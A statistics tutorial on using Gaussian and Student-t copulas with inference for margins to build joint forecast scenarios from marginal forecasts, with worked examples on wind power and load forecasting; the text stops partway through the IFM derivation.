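# Gaussian copulas for joint forecast scenarios, and the inference-for-margins method

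## Separate forecasts, joint scenarios and copulas

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of a future quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. Most probabilistic forecasting systems treat one quantity at a time. For example, a system may issue one distribution for noon temperature in Berlin and another for noon temperature in Hamburg, without specifying how the two temperatures are related. The Gaussian copula method is a common way to add this dependence afterwards. The forecaster estimates a correlation matrix from past forecast errors and uses it to draw joint outcomes, leaving each separate distribution unchanged. Statisticians usually fit the separate distributions first and the dependence second, a procedure called inference for margins (IFM).

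A *marginal forecast* is the predictive distribution of one quantity at one future time. A *joint forecast* is a predictive distribution over several quantities or times together, and a *scenario* is one draw from it, with a value for every quantity and time. For example, a scenario could be one possible sequence of a wind farm's hourly output over the next two days. The *forecast origin* is the date the forecast is issued, and the *horizon* is the time from the origin to the target date.

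A large set of scenarios already contains the marginal forecasts. For example, the 3 p.m. values across all the scenarios give the distribution for 3 p.m. Building scenarios from marginal forecasts requires a further assumption about how the periods depend on each other. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that any set of continuous marginals over two or more periods is compatible with at least two joint distributions that give different probabilities to events involving more than one period.

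### Decisions that need the joint forecast

Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that a manufacturer who sets an alarm limit for furnace temperature minute by minute needs only the marginal forecasts. Joint forecasts become necessary when a decision depends on several quantities or times at once.

Forecasting a total is the simplest task that requires a joint forecast. A grid operator cares about the combined output of many wind farms, and Papaefthymiou and Pinson, in *Modeling of spatial dependence in wind power forecast uncertainty*, point out that separate forecasts for each area neglect the shared errors that moving weather fronts produce. Joint forecasts are also needed to predict when a machine's vibration will first pass its safety limit, or how long pollution will stay above the legal limit. Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios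 of short-term wind power production*, include the operation of combined wind and storage systems among the decisions that separate hourly forecasts cannot support. A battery emptied at noon cannot cover a shortfall at six, so its operator has to know whether a calm noon tends to come before a calm evening. Different variables can also depend on each other. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, give the example of winter road maintenance. Road crews need joint forecasts of temperature and precipitation because ice requires both cold and water.

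Separate forecasts don't give the correlation between their errors, which can substantially change the uncertainty of the total. If two normal forecasts each have a standard deviation of 10 and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 10² + 10² + 2ρ × 10 × 10. Independent errors give a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of 14.1. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 320 and the standard deviation is 17.9. The two columns below show other quantities that change even though the marginal forecasts are identical.

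| | Independent | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| Chance that the total exceeds its mean by more than 30 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Chance that both quantities exceed their own 90% quantiles | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Chance that at least one does | 19.0% | 16.1% |

A planner who assumes independence here holds too little reserve for the total and too much for the difference. They also overestimate the chance of a single crossing of the limit and underestimate the chance of a double crossing.

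The gap widens with the number of terms. Mogliani and Odendahl (2024), in *Density forecast transformations*, two central-bank economists, work through a series in which each month's value is ρ times the previous value plus a random shock with variance σ². The forecaster wants the distribution of the sum over the next *h* months. The true variance of that sum, and the variance that results from treating the monthly forecasts as independent, are

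$$\sigma^2\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(\frac{1-\rho^{j}}{1-\rho}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{1-\rho^{2j}}{1-\rho^{2}}.$$

For ρ = 0.6 and twelve months, the first formula gives a standard deviation of 7.7σ and the second 4.2σ. Accounting for the dependence improves the forecast of the sum by about 7% on a standard score for whole distributions, and by 15 to 18% on scores that emphasise the tails. This example assumes that ρ is known exactly, so the improvements will probably be smaller when the correlation is estimated.

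### Sklar's theorem

A *copula* is a joint distribution whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. It carries dependence and nothing else. Sklar's theorem connects copulas to every other joint distribution. If *F* is a joint cumulative distribution function with marginals *F*₁, …, *F*<sub>d</sub>, then there is a copula *C* such that

$$F(y_1,\dots,y_d)=C\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_d(y_d)\big).$$

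Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals produces a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals. Forecasters rely mostly on this converse, because it lets them take the marginals from one system and the dependence from another source without risk of incompatibility.

When the joint distribution has a density, the theorem takes the form

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_d)=c\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_d(y_d)\big)\,f_1(y_1)\cdots f_d(y_d),$$

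where *c* is the density of the copula. Independence corresponds to *c* = 1 everywhere. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, one term for the dependence and one for each marginal, and this split is what makes estimation in two stages possible.

The copula is unique if every marginal is continuous. Otherwise the joint distribution determines *C* only at the values that the marginal distribution functions reach. Suppose two sites each have a 70% chance of a dry day, and each day is recorded only as "dry" or "wet". The marginal distribution functions take only the values 0, 0.7 and 1, so the joint distribution determines *C* at one interior point, (0.7, 0.7). The value of *C* there is the probability that both sites are dry, and infinitely many copulas have the same value at that point.

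Textbooks tend to present this as a technical loss of uniqueness. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, considers it more serious, because without continuity the part of the copula that the data determine changes with the marginals, so the marginals and the dependence cannot be cleanly separated. In forecasting, the problem affects small counts and rainfall, which has a positive probability of being exactly zero, but not temperatures or most demand totals.

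### Probability integral transforms and calibration

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) is the marginal forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred, *U* = *F*(*Y*). If the forecast was normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the outcome was 110, the PIT is 0.84. PITs put errors measured in megawatts, degrees and euros on a single scale.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events with a forecast probability of 30% should happen about 30% of the time. For continuous, strictly increasing *F*, calibrated forecasts have uniform PITs, and the argument takes two lines:

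$$P(U\le u)=P\big(F(Y)\le u\big)=P\big(Y\le F^{-1}(u)\big)$$
$$\phantom{P(U\le u)}=u.$$

The first line only rewrites the event. The second is the calibration condition, since *F*⁻¹(*u*) is by definition the value that the forecast gives a probability *u* of not being exceeded. If the forecast gives a single value positive probability, such as zero rainfall on a dry day, the PIT jumps at that value. A common fix is to pick a random value within the jump, which restores uniformity but obscures the dependence between sites if each site's value is picked separately.

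Uniform PITs do not prove that a forecast is good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulate a forecaster, first proposed by Thomas Hamill, who assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, one too low, and one with too much spread. Every forecast is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of the PITs differs from uniformity by at most 0.0032. Another of their forecasters, who ignores the day's weather and always issues the long-run distribution, is properly calibrated but vague.

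The right copula depends on the forecasts as well as on the quantities being forecast. Suppose the outcome at each of two sites is a shared weather signal plus independent local noise, each with variance 1. A forecaster who sees the signal has uniform PITs at each site, with no correlation between the sites. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution also has uniform PITs, but the errors at the two sites have a correlation of 0.5 because they include the shared signal. Improving the marginal model can therefore make an old correlation matrix wrong.

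### The Gaussian copula

Passing a PIT through the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, turns it into a *normal score*. The PIT of 0.84 above becomes a normal score of 1. A *Gaussian copula* is the copula of a multivariate normal distribution:

$$C_R(u_1,\dots,u_d)=\Phi_R\big(\Phi^{-1}(u_1),\dots,\Phi^{-1}(u_d)\big).$$

Here Φ<sub>R</sub> is the joint distribution function of normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix *R*. The copula's only parameter is *R*, called the *latent correlation matrix*.

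The forecasts in a Gaussian copula can have any shape, though the name leads some readers to think they must be normal. The copula assumes that the normal scores are *jointly* normal, which is more than calibration guarantees, because calibration only makes each score normal on its own. The entries of *R* are not the correlations of the forecast quantities, as *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. For example, two lognormal quantities whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 1 and a latent correlation of 0.6 have an ordinary correlation of only 0.48.

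Gaussian copulas are known to model joint extremes poorly. With a latent correlation of 0.6, if one quantity exceeds its 90% quantile, the other exceeds its own with probability 39%. At the 99% quantile the probability is 19%, and it keeps falling towards zero at higher quantiles. Where disasters tend to occur together, a Gaussian copula will understate how often they do. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a Student-t copula for such cases.

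### From Sklar to pretrained models

Abe Sklar introduced copulas in a 1959 paper. It doesn't state Sklar's theorem in its modern form, but three of its theorems together imply it. In the 1990s, Joe and Xu's *The Estimation Method of Inference Functions for Margins for Multivariate Models* proposed estimating in two stages, first maximising each univariate likelihood separately and then estimating the dependence parameters. Weather forecasters began working on joint scenarios in the 2000s, because correcting each variable and location separately destroyed the dependence that their physical models had produced. In 2004 Martyn Clark and colleagues published the Schaake shuffle, which borrows rank patterns from historical observations, and in 2009 Pinson and colleagues applied the Gaussian copula to wind-power scenarios. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula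 Processes* (2019) combined the copula with neural networks. Since 2025 the problem has returned with pretrained time-series models, large networks that forecast unfamiliar series without retraining. Many of them output only marginal forecasts, partly for speed. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a Gaussian copula to three such models, because generating paths one step at a time requires a separate model run for every step of every path.

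### Three choices of latent correlation matrix

Anyone who adopts the Gaussian copula still has to choose *R*, and the evidence on the method is largely evidence about this choice.

The *independent baseline* sets *R* to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is still an assumption about dependence, and Choi and colleagues rightly describe independent sampling as one particular coupling among many. It is often implausible across time steps. The paths that Baron and colleagues draw this way jump between high and low values at neighbouring steps.

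A *pooled correlation matrix* is a single *R* estimated from all past forecast origins. *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* (2012), a weather application, uses one matrix for all dates, with separate marginal forecasts for each date. This assumes that current conditions affect the marginals but not the dependence. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) makes the same assumption for asset returns and describes it as a simplification.

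A *subgroup-specific correlation matrix* is estimated only from cases of one kind, such as one season or one region. Clark and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2004, taking the dependence from historical dates whose weather resembled the forecast. Pinson and colleagues take a middle course and continually update a single matrix, so that old errors gradually lose weight.

Estimating a separate correlation matrix for each subgroup makes sense if storms and calm spells produce different patterns of error, but it leaves less data for each matrix. The wind forecasts of Pinson and colleagues run hourly to 43 hours ahead, so each matrix has 903 distinct correlations. One forecast a day gives 365 sets of errors in a year, and splitting them by season leaves about 91 for each matrix.

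## From past forecast errors to joint scenarios, step by step

A forecaster who wants to improve on the independent baseline usually estimates *R* from the record of past forecasts and outcomes. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect the marginal forecasts issued at past origins, together with the values that occurred.
2. Compute the PIT of each outcome, using the forecast issued for that outcome at the time.
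3. Convert the PITs to normal scores with Φ⁻¹. Each past origin now supplies one vector of *d* scores, where *d* is the number of quantities times the number of horizons.
4. Estimate *R* from these vectors.
5. Draw a vector *x* of *d* independent standard normal values and compute *z* = *Lx*. Here *L* is the Cholesky factor of *R*, the lower-triangular matrix for which *LL*ᵀ = *R*.
6. Convert each entry of *z* to a probability, *u* = Φ(*z*).
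7. Apply the quantile function of the current marginal forecast, *y* = *F*⁻¹(*u*). The resulting *d* values are one scenario.

The last three steps produce as many scenarios as the user wants. *COBASE* (2025) describes this as the standard parametric approach in weather forecasting and notes that any other copula could replace the Gaussian one.

The covariance matrix of *Lx* is *LL*ᵀ = *R*, so the draws have the right correlations. They also keep the marginal forecasts. *R* has ones on its diagonal, so each entry of *z* is standard normal, Φ(*z*) is uniform, and *F*⁻¹(Φ(*z*)) has distribution *F*. A small set of scenarios matches the marginal forecasts only approximately. For example, a 1% event is missing from about 13% of sets of 200 scenarios. Choi and colleagues remove this noise in their main experiment by permuting a fixed set of values for each marginal.

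### One draw by hand

Take two quantities with a latent correlation of 0.6. The Cholesky factor has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Suppose the independent normal values are 1.0 and 0.5. The normal scores are

$$z_1 = 1.0,\qquad z_2 = 0.6\times 1.0 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 1.0,$$

and both probabilities are Φ(1.0) = 0.841. Let the current marginal forecasts be exponential distributions with means 10 and 5. The quantile function of an exponential distribution with mean *m* is −*m* ln(1 − *u*), so the scenario is 18.4 for the first quantity and 9.2 for the second. Under independence the same two normal values would give a second score of 0.5, a probability of 0.691 and a value of 5.9. The correlation raises the second value because the first is high.

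The correlation also changes how often both quantities exceed their medians. A median corresponds to a normal score of 0, so this happens when *x*₁ > 0 and 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ > 0. The point (*x*₁, *x*₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from (0, 0), and the directions that satisfy both conditions fill an angle of 90° + arcsin(0.6), or 126.9°. Dividing by the full circle gives

$$P(\text{both above their medians}) = \frac14+\frac{\arcsin(0.6)}{2\pi} = 0.352,$$

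against 0.25 under independence. The marginals play no part in this calculation, so the result holds for any continuous forecasts.

### Which past errors to use

The record should consist of forecasts the model made without having seen the outcomes. Mogliani and Odendahl get theirs by rerunning the forecasting exercise over a past period. In *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024) instead compute PITs on the data used to train their forecasting models. This gives them more origins, but a flexible model can fit its training data too closely. The recorded errors are then smaller than future errors, and their correlations may also differ.

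A forecast origin can be used only once its whole horizon has passed. Pinson and colleagues forecast 43 hours ahead, so their newest complete vector of errors comes from the forecast issued 43 hours ago. They draw today's scenarios with the matrix estimated up to that forecast.

Ideally, all the marginal forecasts also use the same information. If the forecast for one site uses this morning's radar image and the forecast for another does not, a copula will still join them into a valid joint distribution, but that distribution may not be the correct one given either set of information. Mogliani and Odendahl, who take this point from the econometrician Andrew Patton, think it matters little for their own forecasts because these use the same predictors at every horizon. The mismatch is a greater concern when the marginals come from different suppliers.

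### From a few quantiles to a full distribution

Computing a PIT requires a complete distribution function, but many systems issue only a few quantiles. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, forecast the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors with nine quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to interpolate linearly between neighboring quantiles. If the median is 80 MW and the 75% quantile is 100 MW, an outcome of 90 MW has a PIT of 0.625 and a normal score of 0.32. Separately estimated quantiles sometimes cross, for example when the 90% quantile lies below the 75% quantile. Sorting the values in increasing order removes the crossings.

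The forecaster has to supply the tails of the distribution beyond the outermost quantiles. This choice affects more than rare events, because nine quantiles that stop at 2.5% and 97.5% leave 5% of outcomes outside, an average of 1.2 hours in a 24-hour forecast. Pinson and colleagues have 19 quantiles from 5% to 95%, so about four of their 43 hours fall in the tails. They fit a smooth curve through the quantiles, set the limits at zero and full capacity, and give the tails an exponential shape. The documentation of *samps_to_scens*, a scenario function in the ProbCast package for R, has examples that use straight lines from the outermost quantiles to the limits. In their simulations, Mogliani and Odendahl fit a skewed Student-t distribution to five quantiles.

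These choices can give extreme outcomes very different probabilities. Suppose a wind farm's 95% quantile is 40% of capacity. A straight line from there to full capacity spreads the last 5% of probability evenly, so the farm has a 2.5% chance of producing more than 70% of capacity. An exponential tail that fades quickly would make that much less likely.

If the outcome lies outside the range of the forecast, the PIT is exactly 0 or 1, the normal score is infinite, and the correlation is undefined. Adding tails to the forecast prevents most of these cases. Another common fix is to move extreme PITs to a limit such as 0.001 or 0.999, but the result can depend heavily on the limit. A lower limit of 0.001 gives a score of −3.09, and a limit of one in a million gives −4.75. In a record of 50 origins, the squared scores for one quantity should add up to about 50, and this single outcome would contribute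 about 10 with the first limit and about 23 with the second.

Many PITs near 0 and 1 usually mean that the marginal forecasts are too narrow. One of the models Yao and colleagues tested had 90% intervals that contained only 63.4% of outcomes a day ahead, and shifting its quantiles by recent errors raised this to 87.3%. It makes sense to correct the marginals like this before estimating correlations.

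*Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* explains that, for rainfall, a dry day gives only an upper bound on the normal score. If the forecast chance of a dry day was 70%, the bound is Φ⁻¹(0.7) ≈ 0.52. The forecaster can use an estimator that works with the bound directly instead of picking a random value below it.

### Estimating the latent correlations

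The most direct estimator is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the normal scores, which Zhang and colleagues use. It subtracts each quantity's average score before multiplying. Pinson and colleagues omit this subtraction because calibrated forecasts have an average score of zero. If the forecasts are biased, the omission can create a false correlation. Suppose the scores at two horizons are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, but both average 0.5 because the forecasts are too low on average. Without the subtraction, the estimated correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 instead of 0.

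The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It depends only on the order of the PITs, so a single extreme score has little influence and a constant bias in the scores has none. However, it is on a different scale from the latent correlation. For a Gaussian copula with latent correlation ρ, the Spearman correlation *s* satisfies

$$s=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=2\sin\frac{\pi s}{6}.$$

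*Estimation of inter-sector asset correlations* (2021) uses the second formula to recover latent correlations. Spearman and latent correlations are not interchangeable. For example, a Spearman correlation of 0.50 becomes a latent correlation of 0.518.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of origins in which both errors change in the same direction, minus the share in which they change in opposite directions. For the Gaussian copula, τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. The arcsine follows from the argument about medians above, because the difference between two independent draws is also normal with correlation ρ. *Generation and Simulation of Synthetic Datasets with Copulas* (2022) cites evidence that estimating ρ through τ is much more robust than using the usual Pearson estimator. The table shows how the measures correspond.

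| Latent correlation | Spearman | Kendall | Chance that both exceed their medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.194 | 29.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 35.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.713 | 42.8% |

Mogliani and Odendahl put the rank correlations of the PITs straight into *R* and describe this as the maximum-likelihood estimator. Their own formula for the correlation between PITs contains an arcsine, which they don't invert, so their matrix is slightly too close to the identity. The gap between ρ and *s* never exceeds 0.018, much less than the sampling error from 50 origins, which is about 0.1 for each correlation. For twelve quantities with equal variances and a common correlation of 0.518, using 0.50 makes the standard deviation of the total 1.5% too small. Putting Kendall's τ into *R* unconverted would be a serious mistake, since a correlation of 0.6 would be entered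 as 0.41.

The forecaster can also replace each PIT by its rank divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of origins, convert these values to normal scores, and take the Pearson correlation of the scores. The rescaled ranks are never 0 or 1. *Semiparametrically Efficient Estimation of Euclidean Parameters under Equality Constraints* (2016) describes a closely related rank estimator as efficient.

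### Updating the matrix as new errors arrive

Pinson and colleagues expect the dependence between errors to drift, so they keep a running average. When a new vector of normal scores *x*<sub>t</sub> becomes available, the matrix changes to

$$\Sigma_t=\lambda\,\Sigma_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,x_t x_t^{\top}.$$

λ is the *forgetting factor*, which they set to 0.995. The newest vector has a weight of 0.005, and its weight halves every 138 updates. The effective number of observations is 1/(1 − λ) = 200. In the first few updates, new vectors get more weight, so the matrix begins as an ordinary average.

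Their forecasts come out every hour, so 200 observations cover only about eight days. Forecasts issued an hour apart also share almost all their target hours, and eight days contain fewer than five separate 43-hour periods. That is little data for estimating 903 correlations. Pinson and colleagues admit that their choice of λ may look arbitrary, but justify it by the time large weather systems take to move over Europe. Raising λ to 0.999 would extend the memory to six weeks, but the estimates would respond more slowly to change.

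The running average is a covariance matrix whose diagonal entries are average squared scores. These equal 1 only if the marginal forecasts have the right spread. In the wind-farm data the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.95, so the diagonal entries are about 0.90. *Generation of statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production* (Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues, 2007) used an earlier version of the method that drew scenarios from this matrix unchanged. Normal scores with a standard deviation of 0.95 are too close to zero, which makes the probabilities too close to one half. The scenarios then fall outside the central 90% interval 8.3% of the time instead of 10%, and above the 99% quantile 0.7% of the time instead of 1%.

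The 2009 version divides each entry by the two standard deviations concerned:

$$R_{ij}=\frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\,\Sigma_{jj}}}.$$

Rescaling the matrix restores the ones on its diagonal and, with them, the original marginals. Without rescaling, a standard deviation below 1 would make the scenarios narrower than the published marginal forecasts, a correction nobody had decided on. Such a standard deviation does mean that the forecasts were too wide, but it is cleaner to fix this by recalibrating the marginals first, and still rescale the matrix afterwards.

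### Correlated errors and correlated series

*R* describes forecast errors, so estimating it from the raw history of the series gives a different matrix. Choi and colleagues estimate *R* from the history and call the result a proxy for the dependence that remains in the future.

Mogliani and Odendahl's monthly series, a first-order autoregression, shows the difference. Here *a* is its coefficient and ε its shocks, with variance σ². The error of a forecast *h* steps ahead is the sum of the shocks since the origin, each shrunk by the time that has passed since it occurred:

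$$e_h=\varepsilon_{t+h}+a\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+a^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Two errors from the same origin are correlated because they share shocks. The general formula, for *h* > *k* > 0, is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(e_h,e_{h-k})=a^{k}\sqrt{\frac{1-a^{2(h-k)}}{1-a^{2h}}}.$$

With *a* = 0.9, *h* = 2 and *k* = 1, this is 0.9 × √(0.19/0.3439) = 0.67. The one-step error is ε<sub>t+1</sub>, and the two-step error is ε<sub>t+2</sub> + 0.9ε<sub>t+1</sub>. Their covariance is 0.9σ² and their variances are σ² and 1.81σ², which gives the same correlation, 0.9/√1.81 = 0.67. Neighbouring values of the series itself have a higher correlation, 0.9.

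The difference is smaller at later steps. Errors at steps 11 and 12 have a correlation of 0.89, because they share eleven shocks. Errors at steps 1 and 12 have a correlation of 0.14, against 0.31 for values of the series eleven steps apart. For the total over twelve steps, the correct standard deviation is 17.3σ. The raw correlations give 18.5σ, which is 7% too wide, and assuming independence gives 6.5σ, which is 62% too narrow. In this example, the raw correlations are an imperfect substitute for the error correlations but far better than assuming independence.

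The substitute is much worse when the forecasts already account for what makes the series move together. In the earlier example of two sites with a shared weather signal, the history would add a correlation of 0.5 that a forecaster who sees the signal doesn't have in their errors. But good marginal forecasts can still leave strongly dependent errors. The best forecasting model in Yao and colleagues' comparison came close to its stated coverage, yet its errors at neighbouring steps had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.90.

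### Invalid and oversized matrices

A correlation matrix must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance. Pearson correlations computed from complete score vectors always meet this condition, but a matrix estimated one pair at a time may not. This can happen when the forecaster converts each Spearman correlation separately, as in *PC algorithm for Gaussian copula graphical models* (2012), or when missing data leave different forecast origins for different pairs.

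Suppose quantity 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with both quantity 2 and quantity 3, and quantities 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Each correlation is possible on its own, but the two correlations of 0.9 require the third to be at least 0.62. The Cholesky calculation fails in the third row, which involves taking the square root of −0.32.

The matrix here has eigenvalues 2.55, 0.50 and −0.05. The standard repair is to replace the negative one with zero or a tiny positive number, reassemble the matrix and rescale its diagonal to 1, which changes the correlations to 0.87, 0.87 and 0.50. Another option is to blend the matrix with the identity. Here a 4.5% weight on the identity is just enough, and it gives correlations of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.48. If a repair changes the entries by much more than this, the estimates were probably too noisy to use.

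A different problem arises when there are more quantities than past forecast origins. Zhang and colleagues, for example, forecast 286 wind farms for 48 hours, which makes 13,728 quantities and 94 million correlations, but they began testing with one year of hourly data, or at most 8,760 origins. The estimated matrix is then valid but singular, and a standard Cholesky routine may fail on it. The forecaster can still draw scenarios with the estimated covariance by multiplying each past score vector by its own random normal number, adding up the results and dividing by the square root of the number of origins. With such a matrix, however, scenarios can only be combinations of past error patterns.

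Imposing a structure on *R* reduces the number of parameters. The counts below are for the same 286 farms and 48 hours.

| Structure of the latent correlation matrix | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 94,222,128 |
| Ten common factors plus independent noise | 137,235 |
| One matrix for farms times one matrix for hours | 41,883 |
| One matrix for farms times one persistence parameter | 40,756 |
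| Exponential decay with distance and with time | 2 |

Fynn, Gunawan and Zammit-Mangion (2026) use the factor structure in *Neural Inference Functions for Margins for Time Series Copula Models*. They write the covariance matrix as *GG*ᵀ + *I*, where *G* has one row per quantity and one column per factor, and then rescale the diagonal to 1. The result is positive definite for any *G*, so it never needs repair. Choi and colleagues use one correlation matrix for the variables and another for the horizons, so the latent correlation between farm A at hour 3 and farm B at hour 5 is the correlation between the farms times the correlation between the hours. This structure cannot represent a weather front that reaches farm B two hours after farm A, because the correlation between the farms is always highest at the same hour. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier wind-power studies with little historical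 data used exponential decay.

Fewer past forecasts are enough when there are fewer correlations to estimate. Mogliani and Odendahl simulated forecasts for up to twelve quarters, which need only 66 correlations, and their results changed little between 50 and 200 forecast origins.

### Joint extremes and the t copula

A Gaussian copula describes the dependence between two quantities with one number, which is the same for large and small errors and for errors in either direction. The copula can therefore miss features that matter to users. Yao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian copula to a single month of errors. Their scenarios reproduced the distribution of peak loads fairly well but not that of the largest upward ramps. They attribute the mismatch in ramps to the single fixed Gaussian structure.

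The weakness with joint extremes can be measured by *tail dependence*, the limit, as *q* approaches 1, of the probability that one quantity exceeds its *q*-quantile given that another exceeds its own. For a Gaussian copula, this limit is zero at every correlation below 1. The usual definition lets both quantities approach their extremes at the same rate, so Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, checked whether it overlooks some dependence. They proved that letting the rates differ reveals no more tail dependence in the Gaussian case, and they take this as a reason to consider copulas with stronger tail dependence.

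The Student-t copula is the most common alternative. It has the same matrix *R* and one more parameter, the degrees of freedom ν. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives its tail-dependence coefficient as

$$2\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where *T*<sub>ν+1</sub> is the distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the square root is 1.29 and the coefficient is about 0.25. The table gives the chance that the second quantity exceeds a quantile when the first one does, at the same correlation.

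| Quantile | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 38% |
| 99% | 13% | 29% |
| Limit towards 100% | 0% | 25% |

The Gaussian and t copulas give nearly the same probability of a joint exceedance at the 90% quantile, but at the 99% quantile the t copula makes one more than twice as likely. A record of 200 forecast origins contains on average two exceedances of the 99% quantile for each quantity, which is often too few to tell which copula fits better.

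Drawing from the t copula takes one extra step. After computing *z*, the forecaster draws one number *W* from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, multiplies all of *z* by √(ν/*W*), and uses the Student-t distribution function in place of Φ. In the example worked by hand, both normal scores were 1.0. With ν = 4 and *W* = 1, they double to 2.0, both probabilities are 0.942, and the scenario is 28.5 and 14.2 instead of 18.4 and 9.2. *W* is 1 or less in 9% of draws. Because the same multiplier applies to every quantity and horizon, a small *W* makes all the errors large together.

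*Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* defends the Gaussian choice for everyday weather. If a storm is possible, the marginal forecasts probably already reflect it, and the copula only has to describe the variation around them. This is reasonable for extremes that the forecasts anticipate, but it doesn't help when they miss the storm at every site at once, which is what a reserve planner worries about most. Fynn and colleagues regard the t copula as more realistic for financial data.

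The t copula must give joint highs and joint lows the same tail dependence and use one value of ν for every pair. It also cannot reproduce the independent baseline at finite ν. Even with all latent correlations at zero, the shared multiplier produces a tail-dependence coefficient of 0.08 when ν = 4.

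## Inference for margins: what the theory shows

The estimators of *R* described so far treat PITs as data, but PITs are usually estimates because they come from fitted marginal models. The theory of inference for margins (IFM) covers this case. It gives the loss of accuracy from fitting the marginals first, and the correct standard errors for correlations fitted afterwards.

### Splitting the likelihood

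Write α<sub>i</sub> for the parameters of the marginal model of quantity *i*, α for all of these together, and θ for the copula parameters. With a Gaussian copula, θ consists of the correlations in *R*. Taking logarithms of the density form of Sklar's theorem and summing over *n* independent observations gives

$$\ell(\alpha,\theta)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log f_i(y_{it};\alpha_i)}_{\ell_M(\alpha)}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log c\big(F_1(y_{1t};\alpha_1),\dots,F_d(y_{dt};\alpha_d);\theta\big)}_{\ell_C(\alpha,\theta)}.$$

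The copula parameters appear only in ℓ<sub>C</sub>. The marginal parameters appear in both terms, because the copula density takes the PITs as inputs and the PITs depend on α. For the Gaussian copula,

$$\ell_C=-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log|R|+z_t^{\top}\big(R^{-1}-I\big)z_t\Big],\qquad z_{it}=\Phi^{-1}\big(F_i(y_{it};\alpha_i)\big).$$

Shifting the mean of one marginal model moves all its normal scores, and ℓ<sub>C</sub> changes with them.

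The separation is exact for the model, since any α and any θ together give a valid joint distribution. For estimation it is only approximate, because the α that maximises ℓ<sub>M</sub> generally does not maximise the sum. Suppose the errors at two wind farms each have a standard deviation of 1 and a known correlation of 0.9. A long history shows that farm A's errors average zero, but farm B has only 50 observations. Their average estimates B's mean error with a standard error of 0.14. Full maximum likelihood also uses A's errors on the same 50 occasions. If those average 0.2, B's average is probably about 0.18 too high, and correcting for this reduces the standard error to 0.06. Maximising ℓ<sub>M</sub> alone does not use A's errors to estimate B's mean, so the standard error stays at 0.14.

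Forecasters accept the loss of efficiency mainly to reduce computation. A model of ten return series with three volatility parameters each, joined by a Gaussian copula, has 75 parameters. Full maximum likelihood estimates all 75 at once, whereas the two-stage method estimates the three volatility parameters of each series separately, then the 45 correlations together.

### The two stages as one set of equations

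Joe and Xu first maximise ℓ<sub>M</sub> to get the estimates α̂, then insert α̂ into ℓ<sub>C</sub> and maximise over θ. They also allow the dependence parameters to be estimated from separate bivariate likelihoods. For the 903 correlations of the wind-power example, this turns one problem with 903 unknowns into 903 problems with one unknown each, but the assembled matrix may not be a valid correlation matrix.

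Both stages amount to solving a single stacked system, with one equation for each parameter:

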